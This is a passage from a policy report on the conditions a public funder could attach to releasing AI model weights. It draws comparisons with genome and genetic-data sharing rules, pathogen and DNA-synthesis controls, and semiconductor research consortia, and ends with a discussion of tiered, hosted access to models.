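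The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) made this a rule in April 1997. Grantees doing large-scale sequencing had to release stretches of at least 2,000 letters within 24 hours of producing them. Laboratories that didn't comply could expect it to count against them when they next applied for funding. Daily release helped the laboratories coordinate their work and catch errors, and some scholars think it was also meant to discourage patents on genes.

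The rule requiring laboratories to release human genome data is the closest precedent for a duty to publish weights, because the funder imposed it before most of the genome had been sequenced, and the results were available to everyone worldwide. But it left no time to check anything before release. That was acceptable for a reference genome, which is of little use to an attacker. A laboratory that found a mistake could post a better version, and the old one did no harm, whereas old copies of a dangerous model's weights remain dangerous even after a safer version is released.

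NIH extended the idea from data to materials in its 1999 guidelines on research tools, such as cell lines and engineered animals. It told grantees to share tools made with NIH money on simple terms, and discouraged them from claiming rights over recipients' later discoveries. The guidelines did not require grantees to send materials to everyone who asked.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

A private company, Celera, sequenced the human genome at the same time as the public project and published a draft in 2001. Anyone could look at its data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute it, and firms had to negotiate a licence for commercial use. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would publish the same genes by 2003.

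Williams (2010, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*) used this episode to measure how much such restrictions hold back later work. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects health or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Three per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, versus 5.4 per cent of the others.

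Celera did not cause all of this gap, because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical value. Williams dealt with the problem in three ways:

- She adjusted for how much scientists had already published on each gene, which reduced the estimated loss to between 20 and 30 per cent.
- She followed the same genes over time. While Celera controlled a gene, it attracted about 0.11 fewer papers a year, or 45 per cent of the average for all genes.
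- She compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon evened out, but knowledge of what the genes do stayed about a year behind in the second group.

The last comparison matters for the proposal to let a subsidised developer sell its model exclusively for a year before publishing it. Celera's customers paid a lot for a short head start, so a year of exclusive sales could be a real reward. But if models follow the same pattern as genes, other firms would lose about a year of progress and not make it up later.

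The study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition from the company may have sped up the public project, and the hope of selling data was probably one reason Celera entered the race. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have worked better than exclusive rights, and a subsidy with a duty to publish is roughly such a reward. But companies that can't get a national AI model can download a Chinese one, while in 2001 Celera was the only source for its genes. The loss from keeping a subsidised model closed is therefore probably smaller than 20 to 30 per cent, unless the model does something no other model can.

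### Cheaper access to engineered mice

The second study concerns mice that scientists had genetically altered with two methods, Cre-lox and Onco. The chemical company DuPont owned or licensed the patents covering these methods. Researchers who wanted the mice had to obtain costly licences and report to DuPont every year, and DuPont claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 NIH persuaded the company to drop these terms for academics, who could then get a mouse by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee.

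*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) treated the agreements as a natural experiment. Researchers who use a strain of mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. The study compared citations of papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice with citations of papers on mice made by other methods, which the agreements did not affect. About a tenth of the papers in the 2009 version concerned Cre-lox or Onco mice. The published version covered 2,171 mice, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

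Williams, citing a 2008 version, reports that citations of the affected papers rose by 20 to 40 per cent relative to the others. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before, and the citing papers used more keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse. This is good evidence that openness allows uses nobody has thought of yet. The agreements also didn't seem to stop scientists from creating new Cre-lox and Onco mice.

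But the mice were never as open as published weights are. Academics got them from a repository on standard terms, and companies still needed a licence. So the study supports cheap, simple access at least as much as it supports unrestricted release. Celera's data was also free to academics, yet research on the genes it sequenced still suffered, perhaps because of the conditions on commercial use and the threat of patents. The terms of access seem to matter a great deal, and a funder that stops short of requiring publication would do well to copy the one-page form.

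Neither study measures harm from openness, but there was little to measure because human genes and laboratory mice posed little danger to the public.

### Access to human genetic data

NIH's Genomic Data Sharing Policy of 2014 requires scientists to deposit large genomic datasets they produce with NIH funding. The repository controls access to much of the human data, because a person's genome can reveal who they are and which diseases they may get.

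A researcher who wants the data applies to NIH, describes the project and names the people who will work on it. A committee of NIH staff checks whether the project fits the uses the donors agreed to. Approved users may use the data only for that project and must destroy it at the end. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* stresses that they may share it only with people or institutions named in the application. NIH can suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the terms.

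NIH tightened these rules in 2025. From January, new and renewing users had to declare that their computers met a federal security standard written for contractors that handle sensitive government information. In April, NIH ended access for institutions in several "countries of concern", including China and Russia. NIH can do this because it decides each application separately. It could not have kept a Chinese laboratory from downloading the public genome sequence, which is open to anyone.

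The system has its own drawbacks. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees can take months, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary or obscure, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. A small software firm facing a wait of months for a model might well choose another.

### A funder that forbids releasing weights

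In March 2025 NIH applied these rules to AI models. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its parameters (the weights), as a derivative of the data. Researchers may still train such models if NIH approves, but they may share the weights only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the weights when the project closes, though they can apply to renew it.

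A public research funder forbids people to release model weights, to protect privacy. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with the weights might extract a donor's genetic information. The ban does not depend on how capable the model is or whether a criminal could misuse it.

The rule also applies to anyone who uses the data, whether or not they have a grant. A company that trains a model entirely with its own money has to follow it if the data came from an NIH repository, while an NIH grantee who uses only public data does not. AI funders could use the same approach. South Korea bought books and broadcasts for its teams, and a government that supplies more sensitive records could attach limits to them, whatever its general policy on openness.

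NIH described the ban as an interim measure. In May 2025 it asked for ideas on how to share such models without leaking data while encouraging their use (*NIH's Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). In December it proposed revising the 2014 policy and setting common rules for all its controlled-access data.

### Registering laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

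The United States regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins through a general law that applies to laboratories regardless of who funds them. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it can hold anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus, and the FBI checks the staff who will have access. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, accept inspections, and get approval before sending a sample to another registered laboratory.

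Registration at first covered only laboratories that sent or received such samples. Congress extended it to all holders in 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. The FBI later collected about a thousand samples from laboratories that held the same strain and compared them with the powder in the letters. It concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had legitimate access to the strain. A 2011 National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the powder came from.

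The FBI could make the comparison only because few laboratories held the strain. A funder that shared weights with 40 known firms would have a similar list of suspects if they leaked. But if the FBI was right, the checks had failed to stop an insider, and Mistral's model also leaked through an insider.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies. A company can screen an order by comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. American guidance recommended this from 2010 but left it voluntary, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts.

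The White House science office then tried to use research money to make screening standard. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave agencies 180 days to require recipients of federal research funds to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 a new president signed an executive order requiring agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The new policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

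Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (laboratory machines that make DNA), from suppliers on an approved list. Suppliers must verify their customers, submit every order of 50 or more DNA letters to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

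A violator can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. None of the national AI programmes has announced a comparable penalty for misusing or leaking a shared model.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays several criticisms from a report in Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks an attacker could get round the 50-letter threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover older benchtop machines or apply outside the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new tasks.

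The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded laboratories may decide to screen every customer, but they don't have to. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market, and two bills would do so. An AI funder faces the same limit. It can require safety tests for the models it pays for, but a privately funded developer can still publish a more dangerous model without testing it.

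A funder can also refuse to pay for dangerous work. In July 2026 the US government barred federal money for what it classes as dangerous gain-of-function research (Baer, 2026, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*). The term covers experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread.

### Graded levels for biological data

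Bloomfield and colleagues want to control some of the data used to train biological AI models. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels and would leave almost all data unrestricted at level 0. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the share of data that would face limits at only about 1 per cent.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed control on access |
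|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Properties such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | How readily viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
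| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening before access |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Scientists could train a model there, but if they trained it on highly hazardous data, they could not take the weights away. This would be a second ban on releasing weights, and unlike NIH's, it would aim to prevent misuse.

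The proposal could nevertheless make it safer to release other models. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned it on human viruses, and its predictions improved. As with the filtered language models, an attacker needs the missing data to undo the filtering, so a developer can publish the weights with less worry if that data is hard to get.

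Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that the plan covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already online. Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels are hypotheses that still need testing. Some models predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, so restricting laboratory results might achieve less than Bloomfield and colleagues hope.

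Another objection is that controls could slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this about the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but people have to recognise the outbreak first, and early data helps them do that.

Their rules would bind privately funded scientists too. They would also give the decisions to an independent board, because they think a funder is too close to the scientists it supports to judge the risks of their work. An AI ministry that has promised the public a national model could likewise be too close to the project to judge whether the model is safe to release.

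### How far the comparison with weights goes

A thief who takes one vial of a pathogen or one copy of a model's weights can make more, so a small theft can be as serious as a large one. Growing a pathogen takes a laboratory, skill and time, while anyone can copy a weight file exactly in minutes. But an escaped pathogen may spread from person to person without further help, whereas weights have no effect until somebody runs them.

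| What the rule covers | Who can have it | Limits on use | Can the authorities end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public genome sequence | Anyone | None | No |
| NIH controlled-access data | Named users | The approved project | Yes, but they rely on users to delete their copies |
| Registered pathogens | Registered laboratories with vetted staff | Safety and security rules | Yes, and they can inspect the laboratory |
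| Weights released to domestic firms | Firms that qualify | Whatever the contract specifies | They can demand deletion but can't confirm it |
| Published weights | Anyone | The licence, if users obey it | No |

Domestic-only release is closer to NIH's controlled access than to the Bermuda Principles, because the funder knows who receives the file. The funder could also follow NIH in approving each firm for a stated purpose and a fixed period. Pell, the small maker of hospital software, might get Heron's weights for two years to process patient notes. If Pell then used them to write advertisements, it would break its contract even if the advertisements were harmless. The funder cannot approve users this way if the file is published, because no one has to apply for it or say how they will use it.

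But neither NIH nor an AI funder can confirm that a user has deleted its copy. The proposal for levels 3 and 4 would avoid this problem by keeping the data on a secure computer. The equivalent for a model is hosted access. NTI has proposed similar graded access for biological AI tools.

Biotechnology funders usually consider what something is before deciding how widely to share it. They put the reference genome online, require a committee's approval for access to individual patients' genomes, and leave control of anthrax to the registration law. The AI programmes that require or promise open weights have mostly decided before the model exists. Their funding terms may also contradict the terms attached to the training data. If Larkfield trained Heron on patient records under terms like NIH's, publishing the weights would break the data agreement and withholding them would break the funding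 agreement. The funder would have to decide which agreement takes priority before training starts, or keep those records out of the training data.

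## Sharing rules in semiconductor consortia

Since the 1970s, many competing chip makers have paid for research together, often with public money. Such a consortium has to decide which results its members share, who else may have them and what each firm keeps for itself. The early consortia also tried to help domestic firms compete with foreign ones, so they are the nearest precedent for sharing weights with domestic firms or inside a consortium.

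### Japan's VLSI project

In the mid-1970s the Japanese government feared that the country's computer makers would not survive once it opened the market to foreign competitors. In 1976 it joined Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba in a four-year project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means fitting a great many components on one chip.

METI puts the cost of the VLSI project at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, or 40 per cent. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* gives the same subsidy and a total of about 70 billion. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*, an American account, puts the government's share at 60 per cent, but that is roughly the companies' share, so it may have the two figures reversed. The companies had to repay the government once they made a profit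 on the technology, which made the subsidy more like a loan.

The five companies and the state's Electrotechnical Laboratory sent researchers to a joint laboratory, which worked on basic problems, choosing topics on which the companies did not compete. But the companies did most of the research in their own laboratories and competed directly in developing chips. Even so, according to the National Academies, the companies had trouble trusting each other, and it was hard to attract their best researchers to the project.

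By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips. *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan) reports that the project then became a major controversy in trade disputes with the United States. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) describes how the government launched many projects on the same pattern when the Japanese industry slumped in the 1990s. Japan's share of the world chip market kept falling, so the original project's success may have depended a good deal on its timing.

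### SEMATECH's rules on who got the results

In 1987, fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing, in response to Japanese competition. Its budget was about $200 million a year. Public money could cover no more than half, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Defense Department provided the federal share and had access to the technology, though it was not a member. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that federal funding totalled roughly $850 million by the time it ended in 1996.

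Only American-owned chip makers could join SEMATECH, and having factories in the United States was not enough. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company that had an American subsidiary. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) names the company as Hitachi, while *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang) names it as NEC.

Members also got the results before other American firms did. At first SEMATECH licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, then to any American firm for a nominal royalty. Equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for one year. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991. It later dropped the two-year rule. Members kept the right to buy new SEMATECH-funded equipment first, which could put them six to nine months ahead.

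The two-year head start rewarded firms for paying membership dues. An AI funder could similarly give consortium members the weights first and other domestic firms later, but the delay would have to be short. Two years is a long time even in chipmaking, and AI models go out of date much faster than chipmaking methods. Open models may catch up with today's best closed ones in as little as six to nine months.

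The dues also favoured large firms. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent, and one with sales of $5 billion 0.3 per cent. GAO questioned executives at ten non-member companies for *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), and most said their companies had stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford the dues. The ten companies had generally received slight benefits at most, although five of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small firms access to parts of the programme. Pell, the small maker of hospital software in the Larkfield example, would need something similar if Heron's weights went only to a consortium.

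### Members that would not share their secrets

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 per cent of its budget in-house. It would build a chip factory in Austin, Texas, where members could develop better manufacturing methods together. One of its first results was the factory's design. In November 1988 SEMATECH gave its members a technical package and a three-day workshop on the design, and more than 200 of their staff attended. Six members planned to copy the technology in their own factories.

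The members were less willing to share their own methods. William Spencer, who later ran SEMATECH, recalls in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that one company told its engineer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". In the consortium's second year, its managers turned from joint work on manufacturing processes to projects with suppliers of chip-making equipment. Ham and colleagues think the main reason was that members did not want to share processes critical to their success in the market.

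GAO emphasises a different reason. An internal study in 1989 found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) reports that American companies' share of world sales of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on chips, fell from 71 per cent in 1983 to 29 per cent in 1988. The two explanations are compatible, because all the members needed better equipment and could pay for it together without revealing how they used it.

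By 1991 SEMATECH spent about 48 per cent of its budget on outside research, mainly through contracts with suppliers, and used only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity. The suppliers worried that their secrets would leak to competitors, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites and generally let the suppliers own the resulting intellectual property. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH now gave cash to equipment companies instead of developing better ways to make chips.

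Some of the secrecy was unnecessary. Several members told GAO that SEMATECH was most useful as a place to discuss manufacturing problems, and many found through these discussions that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same faults. But each company could still decide what to disclose, and a developer required to share its weights would not have that choice.

### What the members saved on research

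SEMATECH could have raised its members' research spending by getting them to pay for research they would normally have left to others, or lowered it by sparing them from duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow tested which effect was larger with financial data on 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 original members. They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, adjusting for each company's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and conditions in the industry that year.

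Membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent of sales, including the dues. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 per cent as typical. Members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the saving was about

0.014 × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million,

which they round to $300 million a year. They conclude that SEMATECH mostly saved members from duplicating research. In their view this doesn't justify a subsidy, because companies already have a good reason to share costs.

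Their model also allows a rough estimate of how useful the shared research was to each member. With 14 equal members and matching federal money, every dollar a member paid supported $28 of research. Suppose that each dollar of this research replaced *θ* dollars of a member's own. A member that paid 1 per cent of its sales in dues would then reduce its total research spending by 28*θ* − 1 per cent of sales. If the reduction was 1.4 per cent,

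*θ* = 2.4 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.09.

A dollar of shared research replaced only about nine cents of a member's own research, but the arrangement still paid off because 14 companies and the government shared the cost.

Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the study. They obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. When they reran the analysis, an estimate published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points came out at about 0.01, though another, of 1.53 points, came out the same. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. All six SEMATECH members were large producers of many kinds of chip, and when Flamm and Wang compared them only with similar companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They added more companies and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates remained imprecise. They cautiously conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced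 members' research spending somewhat.

Flamm and Wang also reject the inference about subsidies. Suppose two companies each need the same $60 million of preliminary research, then another $50 million each to develop products that will earn $100 million each. Neither will start alone, because it would spend $110 million to earn $100 million. If they share the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and both go ahead, so sharing increases research. The companies might do this without a subsidy, but Flamm and Wang add that research can be worth more to society than to the company that pays for it, even if no competitor learns from it. They think the best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that most members kept paying after the federal money ended.

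The dispute matters for AI because a consortium that trains one model instead of six also saves its members money, but those savings alone are a weak argument for public support. A government would need to show that the model benefits people outside the consortium, or that the members would not have built it without help.

### Foreign partners

SEMATECH's ban on foreign members did not keep its knowledge in the United States. Members could form joint ventures with foreign companies, and equipment makers could sell abroad. In 1992, for example, IBM agreed to develop a memory chip with Toshiba of Japan and Siemens of Germany. GAO warned that such alliances made it hard to tell how much the American economy gained.

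The ban ended because of costs. In the mid-1990s chip makers wanted to move to larger silicon wafers, the discs on which they make chips. Developing the new equipment was likely to cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous generation. SEMATECH opened a project on the new wafers to European, South Korean and Taiwanese companies in 1995, formed an international subsidiary in 1998 and became International SEMATECH in 1999.

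Some people in Washington worried that foreign companies would now get knowledge that American taxpayers had paid for. SEMATECH therefore required the foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished technical data from the years of federal funding, and did not guarantee them licences to its patents. It could separate old results from new ones because it held them as distinct documents and patents. This is harder to do with an AI model. If Larkfield trains the first version of Heron further to make a second, anyone who receives the new weights also receives most of what the public paid for in the old ones.

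### How imec grades its results

Imec, a research centre in Leuven, has worked with competing companies from many countries for decades. It grew out of an effort that the regional government of Flanders started in 1982. Companies that join its industrial affiliation programme send researchers to Leuven and share the cost of work on future chip technology. Imec presents itself as a link between universities, which explore many long-term options, and companies, which need something they can use soon (IMEC, 2010).

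Imec sorts the results by who contributed to them:

- **Shared results.** Imec owns its general research and licenses it to the partners in a programme. A partner can use it but doesn't get exclusive rights.
- **Jointly owned results.** If a partner's researchers help to produce a result, imec and that partner can own it together, and each can use it.
- **Private results.** If a partner pays for work on its own product, it can own the outcome and keep it from the other partners.

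Suppose three companies work together on a better way to clean wafers. All of them can use the basic method, and one can also own a version adapted to its factory. A company can therefore benefit from the shared work without disclosing its best ideas. At first, SEMATECH's members had to work out what to share and what to keep private as they went along.

An AI consortium could copy this arrangement for derivative models. The members might share Heron's original weights, jointly own any version they fine-tune with Larkfield, and keep private the versions they train on their own customers' records. This would make members more willing to take part, but it would settle only their rights against each other. Each member would still hold a complete copy of Heron that could leak, as LLaMA and Miqu did.

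### The partnership on extreme ultraviolet lithography

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print tiny patterns. In March 1997 EUV LLC, a company led by Intel that included Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices, signed an agreement with three US Energy Department laboratories to develop the technology for commercial use. Schacht and McLoughlin's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* explains that critics objected to letting foreign equipment makers use the results.

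American law on such agreements favours companies that will manufacture in the United States. But the chip makers in EUV LLC did not make lithography machines, and few American companies still did. If the chip makers limited the technology to American suppliers, they might never get a machine they could use. The Japanese market leaders, Nikon and Canon, stayed outside the partnership. ASML, a Dutch company, joined in 1999 after promising the Energy Department that it would do research and manufacturing in the United States and buy components there. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the main American company with rights to the technology.

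ASML later became the only company selling EUV machines. The conditions brought some work to the United States but did not create an American supplier, because nothing stopped a foreign company from buying the domestic one. A funder that limits weights to domestic firms faces the same risk, except that a foreign buyer would get a finished model immediately, whereas ASML still had to turn the research into a working machine. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the first research to 1981, and commercialisation and high-volume manufacturing to the period from 2010.

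The United States has nevertheless kept some control over who gets the technology. The Dutch government, at American urging, has since 2019 withheld the export licence ASML needs to sell EUV machines to China. This control is possible because each customer needs a very large machine from one known company, plus spare parts and engineers to keep it running. A government could put similar pressure on the host of an AI model, but not on someone who already has the weights.

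### The American research centre that lost its money

The CHIPS Act of 2022 funded a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies, universities and public agencies would do research together. The Biden administration chose Natcast, a non-profit created for the purpose, to run it. An analysis reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) recommended imec as a model because imec had persuaded leading companies to cooperate in a very competitive industry.

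Companies and universities could join the centre as members. The law also told the funding agencies to adopt policies that would keep intellectual property from the research under domestic control, to protect it from foreign adversaries, and have products based on it made in the United States as far as possible. These rules are less strict than SEMATECH's early ban on foreign members, because they focus on where companies use the results and who controls them. They would be hard to apply to model weights, which a foreign competitor can use without manufacturing anything.

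In August 2025 the Commerce Department under President Trump took back Natcast's funding, arguing that the previous administration had set up Natcast unlawfully. NIST, the federal standards institute, took over the centre. Its first planned award was then $150 million in incentives for xLight, a company developing a new light source for EUV machines. NIST presented the project as a way to commercialise decades of public investment in the national laboratories. In return for the incentives, the Commerce Department would receive $150 million of equity in xLight, whereas a consortium would have asked for results to share among its members.

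Firms that had counted on Natcast's programmes had few alternatives. SEMATECH survived the loss of federal money because its members had paid half the budget from the start and could continue without the government. An AI developer's customers who rely on a publicly funded service also risk being left with few alternatives if its funding ends.

### Manufacturing knowledge and finished models

Members of a chip consortium mostly received knowledge that they still had to turn into a product. In 1998 a new chip factory cost at least $1 billion and used about 40 types of equipment, and making a chip took more than a hundred steps. Engineers often learned a step by trial and error and had difficulty repeating it on another machine or in another factory. Several executives told GAO that SEMATECH's knowledge spread most easily from person to person. More than half of SEMATECH's technical staff were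 therefore on loan from member companies, and they returned to those companies after 6 to 30 months.

This made the knowledge fairly safe to share. A competitor that obtained SEMATECH's documents needed a factory and experienced engineers to profit from them, and a criminal could do almost nothing with them. Weights are much more useful to a stranger because the model works the same way on any suitable machine. A dollar of SEMATECH's research replaced about nine cents of a member's own, whereas a company that receives Heron's weights can avoid nearly the whole cost of training a comparable model. Weights are therefore more valuable both to the companies they are shared with and to thieves.

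The contrast has limits, since the largest models also need expensive equipment and skilled staff. But a company can rent AI chips by the hour, and it has no comparable way to get brief access to a chip factory to test a stolen method.

Chip makers also cooperated because their joint work stopped well short of the product. In 1989 SEMATECH's federal advisory council attributed the government's participation partly to objectives "far enough removed from the product end" of research for members to cooperate, yet close enough to be commercially useful. If Larkfield shares Heron's weights with five competitors, they can sell the same service the next day. AI developers might be more willing to share methods for cleaning data, tools for running models cheaply or tests for dangerous abilities. SEMATECH's common methods for testing equipment are a good precedent, because companies could use them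 without revealing what they made with the equipment.

SEMATECH's work with suppliers is also a precedent for hosted access. Chip makers bought better machines without receiving the designs, and after 1991 non-members could buy them too, with a shorter delay.

| Field and arrangement | What is shared | How it is confined | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: VLSI project | Basic research from a joint laboratory | Five Japanese firms, which kept their own product work separate | No, but others needed factories and engineers to use it |
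| Chips: SEMATECH's early rules | Manufacturing knowledge and early access to equipment | American-owned members first, other American firms later | Future results, yes; knowledge already passed on, no |
| Chips: imec | General research, with separate rights to joint and private results | Contracts with each partner | Future access, yes; knowledge already learned, no |
| Biotechnology: public human genome | The full sequence | Not confined | No |
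| Biotechnology: engineered mice | Living animals and permission to use them | Standard terms for academics, licences for companies | New supplies, yes; mice already delivered, only with the user's cooperation |
| Biotechnology: NIH controlled access | Individual patients' genetic data | Named users and approved projects | Access, yes; deletion of copies depends on the user |
| AI: EU contest | The weights and architecture of a finished model | Not confined, apart from any licence terms | No |
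| AI: Japan's Noetra project | The weights of at least one model a year | Meant for businesses in Japan; the terms for recipients are not settled | Future versions, yes; deletion of copies depends on the user |
| AI: hosted access | Use of a model, without the weights | Accounts, filters and contracts | Yes |

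## Tiered access as the condition instead

Chip consortia and biology funders often settled on something between secrecy and publication, and a funder of AI models can do the same. Under tiered access, firms get the access they need to a model, within the limits set by its tested risk. If the government put this in its agreement with Larkfield, the company would have to offer the country's firms a hosted service as soon as Heron was ready. It would hand over the weights only to firms that needed them, or to the public if the model passed a risk test.

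Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. He proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them the software. The developer could then limit what people do with the system and how far they can modify or reverse-engineer it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* later compared the levels of access between a closed model and a public one, drawing on six months of private meetings between developers and researchers. It concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access increases, while the risk of reinforcing social biases rises at some levels and falls at others. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but later tampering tests are consistent with the finding on malicious use.

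### Five tiers

A funder could require any of the following tiers, or offer different tiers to different firms.

| Tier | What a domestic firm can do | What control remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Send requests and build products on the answers | Filters, logs, account bans, repairs and withdrawal | The host's chips and staff |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a version on its own data | As above, plus tests of each altered version | Testing, and sometimes separate chips, for each version |
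| Work in a secured facility | Examine and change the weights and run its own code | Staff check whatever leaves | Guarded machines, reviewers and waiting time |
| Weights under contract | Run and alter the model on its own machines | Audits, a duty to delete, and exclusion from the next version | Security at every firm |
| Public release after tests or a delay | Anything the licence allows | None over existing copies | Testing and lost time |

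Sharing a host is much cheaper than running a large model alone. At $2 an hour per chip, the price assumed earlier, an eight-chip machine costs about $140,000 a year. Pell, the small maker of hospital software, might keep it busy for only a few minutes a day. If 40 firms with similar needs share the machine, each pays about $3,500, plus a share of the host's staff costs.

Hosted fine-tuning needs surprisingly little computing. In the earlier example, firm A used 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to fine-tune Heron on 10 million tokens. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need

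(2.4 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 6,000 seconds,

which costs about $3. Running the result can cost far more. If the training changes all of Heron's weights, A's version needs its own machine. A can often avoid this by training a small add-on file that adjusts the model's calculations. The host then keeps one copy of Heron and loads each customer's file when a request comes in. It still has to test every altered version, which probably costs more than the training.

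In a secured facility, a firm's engineers can do things that few hosts allow, such as examining the model's internal calculations or merging it with another model. They work on guarded machines under rules much like those proposed for dangerous biological data, so the altered weights have to stay inside. Pell could develop its hospital software there but would still need a host to run it, so this tier suits researchers and testers better than firms with a product to sell.

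Some firms need a copy of the weights, for instance a hospital that has to keep working when its network connection fails. The funder could approve each installation separately, as NIH does with requests for genetic data. Requiring firms to show a need limits the number of copies, which reduces the risk of a leak.

Casper and colleagues discuss two ways to make such a copy safer. Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure machines, so that a stolen file won't run elsewhere. Split deployment puts some of the model's layers on the customer's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's. Neither is ready for wide use. Locking needs specialised hardware that small developers may not afford, and a split language model has to exchange data with the developer for every token. It is also unclear how much of a large model the developer must hold back to stop a customer reconstructing the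 missing layers.

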